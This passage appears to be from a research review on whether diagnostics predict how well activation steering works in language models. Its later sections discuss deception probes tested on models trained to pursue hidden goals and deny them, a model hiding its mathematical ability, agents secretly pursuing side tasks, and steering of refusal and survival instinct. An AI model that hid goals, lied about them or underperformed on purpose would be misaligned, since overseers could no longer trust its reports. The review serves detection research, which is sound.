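Most recent uses of generalizability theory in AI research concern the scores that language models give or receive. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and machine marking of a Chinese language exam. In the applications reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance, while repeated runs mattered much less. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats the AI systems as the objects of measurement and finds that one part of the error remains however many test items are added. Steering scores like those of Jin and colleagues depend on a single judge, so adding a second judge might be more useful than adding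 many prompts.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied the theory to interpretability. Researchers have tried to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. They compute a direction, as they would a steering vector, from prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. The model's score is how well that direction separates new examples. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and computed the score for all 36 pairs in four Qwen2.5 models.

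Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from differences between models, and the generalizability coefficient for a single pair of prompts was 0.018. Unlimited test examples would raise the coefficient only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.54. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the pair, so a researcher could have concluded that scores rise or fall with model size by choosing different wording. Noël estimates that a dependable comparison would need about nine pairs, even if the models differ as much as earlier published scores suggest.

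The directions changed with the wording too. Directions from the same pair of prompts but different examples were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. A steering vector can therefore look stable when researchers vary the examples but not the wording. Similarly, Braun's instruction-style prompts produced consistent but weaker vectors.

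The exact coefficients are uncertain because they are based on four models. When Noël repeated the analysis on two other model families, the coefficients for the three families ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, still far below the conventional target of 0.80. The study compares models on a single concept, and it does not test whether the score predicts behaviour. To estimate a validity coefficient in the same way, researchers would need to measure a diagnostic and a criterion for many concepts of several types, using separate prompts for the two measures and more than one model.

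## Tests on concepts the diagnostic has not seen

Measuring the diagnostic and the criterion on separate prompts removes shared error, but it doesn't show whether the diagnostic works on a new concept. To test that, researchers have to hold out whole concepts while building the diagnostic, then try it on them. Recent studies have done this with far more concepts than Billa's 24 word pairs. Their predictors usually do worse on unseen concepts, and related work finds that methods that detect a concept well are often bad at steering it.

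### Held-out prompts and held-out concepts

Suppose a researcher has 20 concepts with 50 prompts each. To test on held-out prompts, the researcher fits a predictor of steering success on 40 prompts per concept and tests it on the other ten. Every concept appears in both the fitting and test data, so the predictor can score well by learning that "country" steers easily and "season" does not. That is useful to someone who will steer the same concepts again, but not to someone who wants to steer a new one. To test on held-out concepts, the researcher fits the predictor on some of the concepts and tests it on the others.

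With few concepts, the usual method is leave-one-concept-out testing, which is cross-validation with a single concept left out each time. The share of variation that its predictions explain is the held-out R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y_c − ŷ_c)² / Σ(y_c − ȳ)²

Here y_c is the measured effect for concept c, ŷ_c is the prediction made without c, and ȳ is the average effect. In the earlier correlation example, the six invented concepts had a Pearson correlation of 0.74, so a line fitted to all six explains 55% of the variation. A line fitted without "country" predicts a rise of 0.07 for it, but the actual rise was 0.40. Over all six concepts, the held-out R² is −0.45, so the predictions are worse than guessing the average every time.

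A fully held-out set is a stricter test than leave-one-out, because nobody looks at its results until the diagnostic is final. If researchers change their method after seeing leave-one-out results, every concept has influenced the method.

A formula with no fitted parameters doesn't need held-out concepts if the researchers fixed it before seeing the results. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a simple one on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, punctuation habits, public figures and forms of misalignment. They expected steering to work better for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were further apart. The correlation was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relation. Braun's separability predicted steering across 36 behaviours, perhaps because it divides the distance by the spread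 within each group. It is also unclear what Bas and Novak measured, because they describe the separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores.

Their results also show that not all safety-related behaviours are hard to steer, although Billa's danger family was. Hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy were among the behaviours for which steering improved most over prompting.

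### A predictor tested on 30 unseen concepts

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of familiar and unseen concepts. They compiled 150 concepts, 50 at each of three levels of abstraction. Low-level concepts concern surface form, such as answering in uppercase. Mid-level concepts concern how the answer proceeds, such as asking a clarifying question. High-level concepts concern persona, topic or framing, such as answering like a lawyer.

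Fan and colleagues steered three small models on the same 50 everyday requests. They used two kinds of steering vector, one at 45 strengths and the other at 18, which produced about 1.4 million answers (150 × 50 × 63 × 3). GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense). Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of vector. Steering succeeded about half as often for low-level concepts as for the others.

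The predictor needs only the start of each answer. The model generates up to six tokens with steering, then processes the same tokens without it. Because the text is identical, any difference in the activations comes from the steering vector. Let h̃ be the steered activations at one token and layer, h the unsteered ones, and v the steering vector. The main features are

cos(h̃, v), ‖h̃ − h‖, cos(h̃, h), cos(h̃ − h, v)

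In order, these features measure how closely the activations align with the steering vector, how far steering has moved them, how much of their original direction remains, and how much of the movement still follows the vector. Other features track how these quantities change from token to token, and two more give the vector's length and the steering strength. A series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, predicts a label from the features.

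Fan and colleagues score the predictions by macro-F1. For each label, precision P is the share of predictions of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of true cases that the predictor finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average over the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Suppose 40 attempts are under-steered, 20 successful and 40 over-steered. A predictor that calls every success under-steered and gets the rest right is 80% accurate. Its F1 scores are 0.80, 0 and 1, for a macro-F1 of only 0.60.

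The researchers chose 30 concepts at random, ten per level, and excluded them from training. For the other 120, they held out some prompts. The table gives macro-F1 on familiar concepts and then on unseen ones, for steering vectors computed as a difference of averages.

| Features | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.72 |
| The four main features | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.74 → 0.72 |
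| Vector length and strength only | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.52 | 0.78 → 0.64 |

The bottom row shows why held-out prompts are not enough. Vector length and steering strength contain no information about how the model responded, yet on Llama they did almost as well as the full set for familiar concepts. This is probably because each concept has its own vector length, so the trees can use the length to identify the concept and match it to the strengths that worked. That doesn't help with new concepts, where the score drops by 14 points.

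The full set of features does best on familiar concepts in nearly every case, but the four main features alone match or beat it on unseen concepts in four of the six combinations of model and steering method. The margins are at most three points over 30 concepts, so they could easily be due to chance.

A macro-F1 of 0.70 is also hard to compare with Billa's correlation over word pairs. The F1 is computed over single attempts, each at a given strength, so much of the task is to tell weak steering from excessive steering. The predictor found 87% to 93% of the over-steered answers but mistook 20% to 37% of the successes for under-steering. It could get such scores without ranking concepts well by how easily they steer.

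The predictor is more clearly useful for choosing a steering strength. Fan and colleagues tried up to 20 strengths for each request, starting with those the predictor rated most promising. They found a working strength about 98% as often as when they tried all 45, while generating about 11% as many tokens. The results were only slightly worse on unseen concepts. But the method requires a short steering run at every strength, whereas logit-lens accuracy requires none.

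### Predicting side effects on other behaviours

Steering a model towards one behaviour often changes others. A harmless change in style, for example, could also weaken refusal. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered towards the 47 to 52 behaviours that responded reliably in each model, and a judge model scored the answers on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect.

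A common way to predict side effects is to compute the cosine between two steering vectors, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. To test this, Ong and colleagues held out each behaviour in turn. They fitted a line from cosine to side effect on the pairs that didn't involve that behaviour, then predicted the side effects for the pairs that did. The held-out R² was 0.06, 0.01 and 0.19 on the three models. With the best variant of the cosine for each model, it was 0.22, 0.23 and 0.19. Even 0.23 is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best variant after seeing the results.

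Cosine similarity can't capture all side effects because it is symmetric, while steering towards one concept can affect a second concept differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

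Some researchers use the cosine with the refusal direction as a safety check. If a new steering vector is nearly at right angles to that direction, they expect steering to leave refusal alone. Ong and colleagues correlated this cosine with the measured change in refusal over about 50 behaviours per model:

| Model | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.22 | −0.47 to 0.06 |
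| Gemma-3-12B | −0.13 | −0.39 to 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.39 to 0.19 |

The check would be useful only if the correlation were clearly positive, and the intervals exclude even a moderate positive correlation. A low cosine is therefore no evidence that a steering vector is safe. This result applies to how strictly the model refuses on the study's prompts, which include borderline requests, not to how well it resists deliberate attacks.

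Ong and colleagues propose a method that treats the two behaviours differently. From ordinary, unsteered text, they learn a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the layer where they steer. They also train a probe r_j for each behaviour j at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering towards behaviour i on behaviour j is

M̂_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

where v_i is the steering vector for i. Swapping the two behaviours changes the prediction, and j doesn't need a working steering vector of its own.

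The rank correlations between the method's predicted side effects and the measured ones were 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the ordinary cosine. Given the measurement error, correlations could have reached 0.79 to 0.91. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes detected reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the method's correlations were 0.16 to 0.30.

The method looks better when it only has to predict whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. For the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it was right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time, and the ordinary cosine was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time on its own top tenth. On comparable pairs, the method led the cosine by one to four points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor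 who checked only the method's top tenth would also miss about four-fifths of the largest actual side effects.

Held-out results can also influence a method's design. Ong and colleagues disclose that an earlier version of their method, with a fixed setting for learning W, performed worse than a simpler one on Gemma-3-12B. They then introduced a procedure that chooses the setting without using the held-out behaviour. Each prediction still excludes that behaviour's side effects, but they made this change after seeing results for all the behaviours. Testing on behaviours they had not used during development would have avoided this problem.

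### Methods that detect concepts well may steer them badly

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) had already tested 500 concepts rather than dozens. It took the concepts from labels that an automated system had given to sparse autoencoder features, and compared ways of detecting and steering each concept in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The steering score, which Jin and colleagues also used, ranges from 0 to 2.

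| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Probes and differences of averages detected concepts equally well, but the probes' directions steered less than half as well. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

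Across the eight methods that work on the model's activations, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.29, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.83. This correlation compares methods, so within one method, the concepts that are easier to detect might still be easier to steer. That would be hard to see for the best detectors, because an average of 0.94 leaves little room for concepts to differ. Wu and colleagues also trained the steering methods on examples of every concept, so the benchmark holds out instructions but not concepts.

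The same gap appears in models that process images. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tried to remove unwanted concepts from the vector h that represents an image. If v is a concept's direction, with length 1, the corrected vector is h − (v · h)v, which has no component along v. In one experiment, they added watermarks to photographs, which made a classifier less accurate, and measured how much of the accuracy loss remained after they removed the watermark concept from h.

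With the image model SigLIP, a linear classifier detected two kinds of watermark with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.97, but removing its direction still left 39% and 69% of the accuracy loss caused by the watermarks. A method that finds the main direction of difference between clean and watermarked copies had F1 scores of only 0.51 and 0.54, but removing that direction left 4% and 15% of the loss. For images with added noise, nearly every method detected the noise perfectly, but none recovered more than about 7% of the lost accuracy.

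One explanation Zaigrajew and colleagues mention is that a classifier's weights also filter out irrelevant variation, so they may not point in the direction in which the concept shifts the activations. This study compares methods rather than concepts, so it supports the warning about detection scores but does not provide a validity coefficient for new concepts.

### Large lists are not necessarily representative

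The AxBench concepts come from a list of about 16,000, so researchers can sample from a known population. But the list consists of automatically labelled features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels favour individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Fan and colleagues rejected the list because many entries, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", were too specific to fit a wide range of requests.

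In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) later replaced the AxBench list with a smaller, more structured one. They used a language model to generate 72 concepts in three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), then had people check the data. Each domain has three levels of detail. For example, a broad goal might be to express enthusiasm, a narrower one to use celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest to include the word "hooray".

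On Gemma-2-9B, steering with a difference of averages scored about 3.0 out of 4 for the broad goals, 2.9 for the middle level and 0.1 for the narrowest. The unsteered model did about as well at the narrowest level. Prompting scored near 3 at all three levels. A benchmark of mostly narrow concepts would therefore make steering look much worse than a benchmark of broad ones, even if both had hundreds of entries.

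| Study | Concepts | Source of the list | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 500 | Labels of autoencoder features | Instructions |
| Fan and colleagues | 150 | Response styles, personas and topics | Prompts and 30 concepts |
| Xu and colleagues | 72 | Hierarchy generated by a language model | Questions |
| Ong and colleagues | 67 | Behaviours of AI assistants | Each behaviour in turn |
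| Bas and Novak | 50 | Five categories of behaviour | Nothing, as they fitted no predictor |

A random held-out sample supports conclusions about the list it came from. Fan and colleagues' 30 held-out concepts have the same author, requests and judge as the 120 training concepts, and many have close relatives among them. The list has separate concepts for answers with exactly three and exactly five bullet points, and for answers in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. If a held-out concept has one such relative at the same level, there is a 40/49 (82%) chance that the relative is in the training set. Keeping related concepts on the same side of the training-test split would make the test harder, and training on the low and middle levels and testing on the high level would make it harder still.

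The behaviours studied by Ong and colleagues overlap less obviously. Their scores vary largely independently in ordinary text, but about 64% of the variation in steering effects follows a single pattern, from shorter answers to longer, more elaborate ones. As a result, a new behaviour's side effects can be predicted by copying those of the most similar behaviour already measured. This gives a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.52, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for Ong and colleagues' own method on the same test, but it requires many steering experiments first. It would probably work less well for a behaviour unlike any already measured.

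These lists contain few safety-critical concepts. Fan and colleagues' 150 concepts include giving a warning and discussing risks, but not deception, refusal or power-seeking. Ong and colleagues include ten safety behaviours. Their method's rank correlations for these behaviours were 0.11 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.07 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.22 and 0.27 over all 67 behaviours. A baseline that predicts each behaviour's average side effect did better on the ten safety behaviours, at 0.13 and 0.18. Their method scored 0.18 and 0.23 on the four behaviours they consider central to safety, which was better than the baseline, but a ranking of four items is a very rough test.

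## Tests on refusal, deception and other safety-critical concepts

Safety-critical concepts are scarce in these lists and also harder to score. A researcher can check a one-token answer such as "France" without knowing more about the model, but to judge whether a model has deceived someone, they need to know its goal and the rest of the conversation. Confirmed cases of deception are rare, so researchers usually stage them. If they mislabel the staged cases, they validate the diagnostic against a wrong criterion, and collecting more cases of the same kind does not help.

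### Deciding which answers are deceptive

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples they need to test such a detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, whereas a stick insect misleads predators only through its appearance. It can be hard to tell which of these a language model's behaviour resembles. For example, a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may simply have learned a fixed response to the name. To find out, they would have to vary the situation, including what the listener seems to believe, and see whether the model adapts.

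Many tests ask the model to play a character with something to hide. In one, the model is a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in character, but it also described its character's posture and tone of voice, as a short story would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most likely write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers. A novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not deceiving the reader, so it is unclear whether a deception detector should respond to the lie Gemini told in character.

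Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A test that labels "I am Qwen" a lie because Gemini gives a different answer elsewhere may therefore mislabel a sincere answer.

Labelling errors, such as counting role-play as lying, can greatly change a detector's AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance. Suppose that 30 of 100 supposed lies are really role-play, and that a perfect detector of strategic deception scores those 30 like honest answers. Its AUROC would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If all the supposed lies were role-play and none of the honest answers were, a detector that responded only to fiction would have an AUROC of 1.

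### Features related to refusal

Refusal is easier to observe than deception, because it is usually clear from the answer whether the model has helped. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested diagnostics for steering a model towards refusal with single features of a sparse autoencoder. Their main diagnostic, neighbour density, is the average cosine between a feature's direction and the 50 nearest directions in the autoencoder's dictionary. It requires no text from the model. The criterion is the smallest steering strength α that raises the refusal rate B on 100 prompts by ten percentage points:

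α*(f) = min{α : B(α, f) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

Khan and colleagues tried eight strengths between 0.25 and 20. They expected a negative correlation between density and α*, because pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones, so features in crowded neighbourhoods should need less strength. The table gives Spearman correlations, with the number of features in brackets.

| Model and layer | All tested features | Features that reached the threshold |
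|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | −0.21 (100) | −0.29 (88) |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | −0.39 (100) | −0.44 (89) |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | −0.22 (100) | −0.51 (73) |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −0.52 (75) | −0.55 (73) |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | −0.26 (100) | −0.33 (54) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | −0.19 (300) | −0.19 (300) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | −0.22 (300) | −0.22 (300) |
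| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 0.28 (113) | 0.01 (98) |

Khan and colleagues emphasize the right-hand column, which leaves out features that never reached the threshold. But a user cannot know in advance which features those will be, so the left-hand column better indicates how useful the diagnostic would be. The difference between the columns is largest at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, where including the 27 unresponsive features weakens the correlation from −0.51 to −0.22.

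The sign reverses on Qwen, where features in denser neighbourhoods were more likely to be unresponsive. Among the features that did respond, density had no relation to the strength required. Khan and colleagues attribute this to how the Qwen autoencoder was trained, including a filter that removed some unusually large activations. The Llama autoencoder was trained with the same basic method but shows the expected sign, so the method alone cannot explain the reversal.

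The tested features are also a small and unusual selection. The dictionaries contain 16,384 to 131,072 features. Khan and colleagues ranked these by how much more often they were active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. They then set each one to a fixed strength and discarded those that barely changed the model's output probabilities, which left 75 to 300 features per condition.

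Both steps can restrict the range. The ranking does this indirectly if a feature's activity is related to its neighbour density. The output check comes close to selecting on the criterion, because a feature with almost no effect on the output is unlikely to change refusal. Removing such features excludes many clear failures before the test, and this would usually weaken the correlation. The Case II formula does not cover this kind of selection. Khan and colleagues also report the spread of neighbour density only for the features they kept.

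An upward correction might not be appropriate anyway. Someone who applied the same two filters would be choosing among similar features, so the uncorrected correlation would be the relevant one. But they would already have intervened on 300 features to run the output check, which removes part of the advantage of a diagnostic that needs no interventions. On Llama, the correlations were among the weakest even though the check excluded none of the 300 features.

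The criterion is also inaccurate, because Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and missed answers that declined without a standard phrase. Compared with an independent judge on 160 answers, the search found only 46 of 80 refusals (57.5% recall) and wrongly counted one other answer as a refusal. Khan and colleagues conclude that the true correlations are probably stronger than the reported ones. That would follow if the search missed refusals equally often for all features, but its agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a strength of 10 and 50% at 20. Scores are therefore less accurate for features that need a high strength, which could raise or lower the reported correlation.

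Even the strongest result, −0.55 over 73 features, has a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.36. Neighbour density and the other diagnostics separated easy features from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82, so they could help a user decide which features to try first. They could not predict the strength itself, because a regression on them explained at most 7% of its variation in cross-validation.

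All the features come from one behaviour, refusal, so these correlations do not show whether refusal is easier to steer than deception. They may also depend on something specific to refusal. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. A crowded neighbourhood may help only when the neighbours promote the same behaviour, and the neighbours of power-seeking features might not.

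### Refusal across layers and in agents

Billa's refusal demonstration, which used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, has a much higher correlation of 0.945. The diagnostic is how well each layer separates the two kinds of prompt, rather than logit-lens accuracy, and it is compared with the effect of steering at eight layers. Billa presents the result as preliminary evidence that the approach extends beyond single-token answers.

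The eight points in this correlation are layers of one small model, all tested on the same concept. The interval would be 0.71 to 0.99 if the layers were independent, but they are not, and both measures rise with depth. Like Billa's other correlations over layers, this one may help someone choose a layer, but it cannot show which concepts are easier to steer. The danger family cannot show this either, because it is a single word pair with a different diagnostic.

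*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* also concerns refusal, but asks what happens when a model moves from ordinary chat to work as an agent, calling tools over several turns. For each setting, the paper estimates m, the steering strength at which the model's response is halfway between its lowest and highest levels. The criterion is the shift

dEC₅₀ = m_agent − m_chat

Llama-3.1-8B needed somewhat more force as an agent than in chat (5.9 compared with 4.8), while Gemma-3-12B needed only 62% as much. Comparing the settings at a single strength would be misleading. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect in the agent setting ranged from 0.8 to 10 times the effect in chat, depending on the strength. In the other four scorable cases, which setting had the larger effect also depended on the strength.

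The paper then tested whether diagnostics could predict the shift, leaving out one model at a time. Only four models had all the necessary scores. One diagnostic, Billa's perturbation sensitivity, measures how strongly the later layers amplify a small random change to the activations.

| Predictor | Average error | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift of the other models | 9.4 | 0 |
| Logit-lens accuracy | 68.8 | −312.9 |
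| Perturbation sensitivity | 3.0 | 0.91 |
| The paper's own predictor | 0.3 | 0.999 |

Logit-lens accuracy predicted the shift very poorly, with squared errors more than 300 times those from guessing the average. This does not contradict Billa, who used logit-lens accuracy to predict steering within one setting. Refusal also has no single correct next token, so the paper had to use a fixed set of refusal and compliance tokens. Perturbation sensitivity did predict the shift on these four models. The paper does not score Fan and colleagues' early-token features, because that would have required a success label for every steering attempt. A test of Braun's directional agreement and separability was planned but had not been run.

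With four models, neither success is strong evidence. All four shifts are negative, so a rule that always predicts a negative shift would get every sign right. The only model with a clear positive shift, Llama-3.1-8B, is missing because the paper's predictor was too noisy to calculate for it. The R² of 0.999 depends on one way of scaling the measurements, and the alternatives the paper describes as defensible all gave an R² below zero.

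In the earlier data, the predictor had ranked four and then five models perfectly. Gemma-3-12B then provided a better test. Before measuring it, the author recorded a prediction that its shift would be positive and, relative to the model's scale, the largest of all. The actual shift was clearly negative. A random ranking of four models is perfect one time in 24, and trying several predictors makes it more likely that at least one will produce a perfect ranking by chance.

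### Separability for five behaviours

Researchers can test behaviours with multiple-choice questions so that each question has a single correct answer. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for refusal, power-seeking and six other behaviours. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) checks whether results from this format carry over to ordinary text. It tests Braun's separability measure, d′, on five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B: survival instinct, corrigibility (accepting correction by people), sycophancy, hallucination and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later).

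Separability worked well for choosing a layer. For each behaviour, Hundia and colleagues steered only at the three layers with the highest d′, instead of at all 22 candidates. On multiple-choice questions, steering at these layers achieved a median of 97% of the gain available at the best layer. In open-ended text, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on which activations they used to build the steering vector.

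They also tested whether they could use separability to tell if steering had worked on an individual answer. They ran the model again on the steered answer, this time without the steering vector, and projected its activations onto the line between the two training averages. An answer on the positive side should show the behaviour. They compared this prediction with the actual answer using the Matthews correlation, which is 1 when two yes/no labels agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

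| Behaviours, on multiple-choice questions | Highest d′ | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward, corrigibility, hallucination | About 5.0 to 10.0 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Survival instinct, sycophancy | About 1.7 to 2.5 | −0.07 to 0.30 |

The check worked for some safety-related behaviours and failed for others, and d′ correctly indicated which. But the d′ values of the five behaviours form two clusters, with none between 2.5 and 5.0, so the data cannot show where the check stops working. In open-ended text, the results varied widely between behaviours, models and types of steering vector, even though the concepts were the same.

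Well-separated behaviours were easier to steer on Gemma and Qwen, where myopic reward, corrigibility and hallucination each gained more accuracy at the best layer than survival instinct or sycophancy did. On Llama, however, survival instinct gained 32 percentage points, as much as myopic reward and more than corrigibility, which started at 86% and could gain at most 14 points.

How easily survival instinct can be steered also depends on how the vector is built. When Hundia and colleagues built it from activations averaged over whole responses, the survival instinct score in Qwen's open-ended text rose only from 0.39 to 0.45 at the best layer. When they used the activations just before the response, it rose from 0.41 to 0.99. A single steerability score for survival instinct would therefore reflect the method as much as the concept.

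### Deception probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie

For a deception probe, a held-out concept is a kind of lie that was not in its training data, and results on these have been mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the others, but these probes did not detect sycophantic lies or what the paper calls "expectation-inverted" lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance, which means it had found a real difference but usually scored true statements as lies and lies as true. Training on all the categories together gave good results on every one, which shows that one direction can cover them all, but not that it would detect a kind of lie missing from the training data.

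An alternative is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) did this for 16 types and tested every probe on artificial examples of every type. Some probes were nearly perfect on the type they were trained for (the matched probes), with an AUROC of 0.999 for evasion and 0.993 for hoaxes. The matched probe beat a general baseline for 12 types, but it was among the best three probes for only eight, compared with three expected by chance. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but the matched probe is often not the best one.

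The paper also chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The ranking was least stable on datasets where the probes performed poorly, which is also where a user would most need help choosing.

The training data may explain many of the failures. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on statements made by characters with false beliefs about the world. All eight are linear, so the paper treats this mainly as a comparison of their training data. A probe can easily learn something that happens to accompany lies in its training data, such as an instruction to be dishonest.

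*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far, obtained with much broader training data (163,016 conversations from 28 sources). It avoids the question of intent by detecting knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. In the training data, the conversation itself shows what is true, for example when a tool returns one result and the model reports another. Most conversations end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", to which the model gives a true or false reply.

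Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. One test used eight versions of a Qwen model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each version about its real goal and about goals it did not have. The probes distinguished true denials from false ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the versions, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the other three. They report that earlier work by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting.

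Another test used Chinese models' answers to 90 politically sensitive questions. All four types of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. In simulated agent work, where some agents secretly pursued a second task, the best probe reached 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' visible actions. Performance in the agent test was still improving when the training data ran out.

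These results show that a probe can detect falsehoods of a kind absent from its training data, but they probably overstate how well it would do on less clear-cut cases, because both tests compare extreme groups. A judge model scored each political answer from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only those above 90 or below 10. For hidden goals, they kept false denials that a monitor flagged after reading the model's reasoning, and honest denials that it did not flag. The tests also resembled the training data in format, since they added the same kind of follow-up question that ends most of the training conversations.

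A simpler method did about as well as the probes on the hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. This method's median AUROC over the eight versions was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. The probes did better in the agent test, where the best probe for each agent detected more of the harmful steps at the same rate of false alarms.

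The probe's results can also depend on who the user appears to be. One version of the model steered business customers towards a particular cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 when the model denied this goal to business customers, but 0.75 when it made the same denial to free users, and the probe flagged almost none of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free users, the model may in some sense believe that it has no such goal. An auditor who tested only as a free user would probably miss the goal.

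They offer a similar explanation for the 0.63, which came from a version trained to hide its mathematical ability. After they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93, and a separate tool for describing activations also suggested that the model had not believed it had the goal. This explanation may well be right, but if researchers question the label whenever the probe disagrees with it, they can no longer use the label to test the probe. They would need to establish what each model believes before looking at the probe's scores.

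Other test sets have the same labeling problem. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests probes on four kinds of lie, including false claims to be human and deliberately wrong answers to harmful questions. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B an earlier version of the harmful-question test, it often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so deliberately. The test would count this as a lie, although it is closer to an open refusal than to deception.

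The gap between detection and steering that Wu and colleagues found for ordinary concepts also appears for deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used both probes and steering on lies that a model told under instruction and lies it told unprompted, and found cases in which the probe and steering results disagreed.

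## Tests on other models and larger models

Billa tested both repeating a diagnostic's measurements on a larger model and using a small model's scores to choose concepts for the larger one. Model names usually give the size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so Qwen-7B has about seven billion.

### Five sizes of Pythia

The Pythia models share an architecture and training data but differ in size, so they suit this question well. Billa compared peak logit-lens accuracy with the effect of steering in five of them, using the same 23 word pairs in all five. The table adds Fisher intervals and, in the last column, the correlation that the floor effect alone could produce.

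| Parameters | Correlation | 95% interval | Families with peak A_lin above 0.1 | Expected from the floor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.42 | 0.00 to 0.72 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 410 million | 0.71 | 0.41 to 0.87 | 6 | 0.58 |
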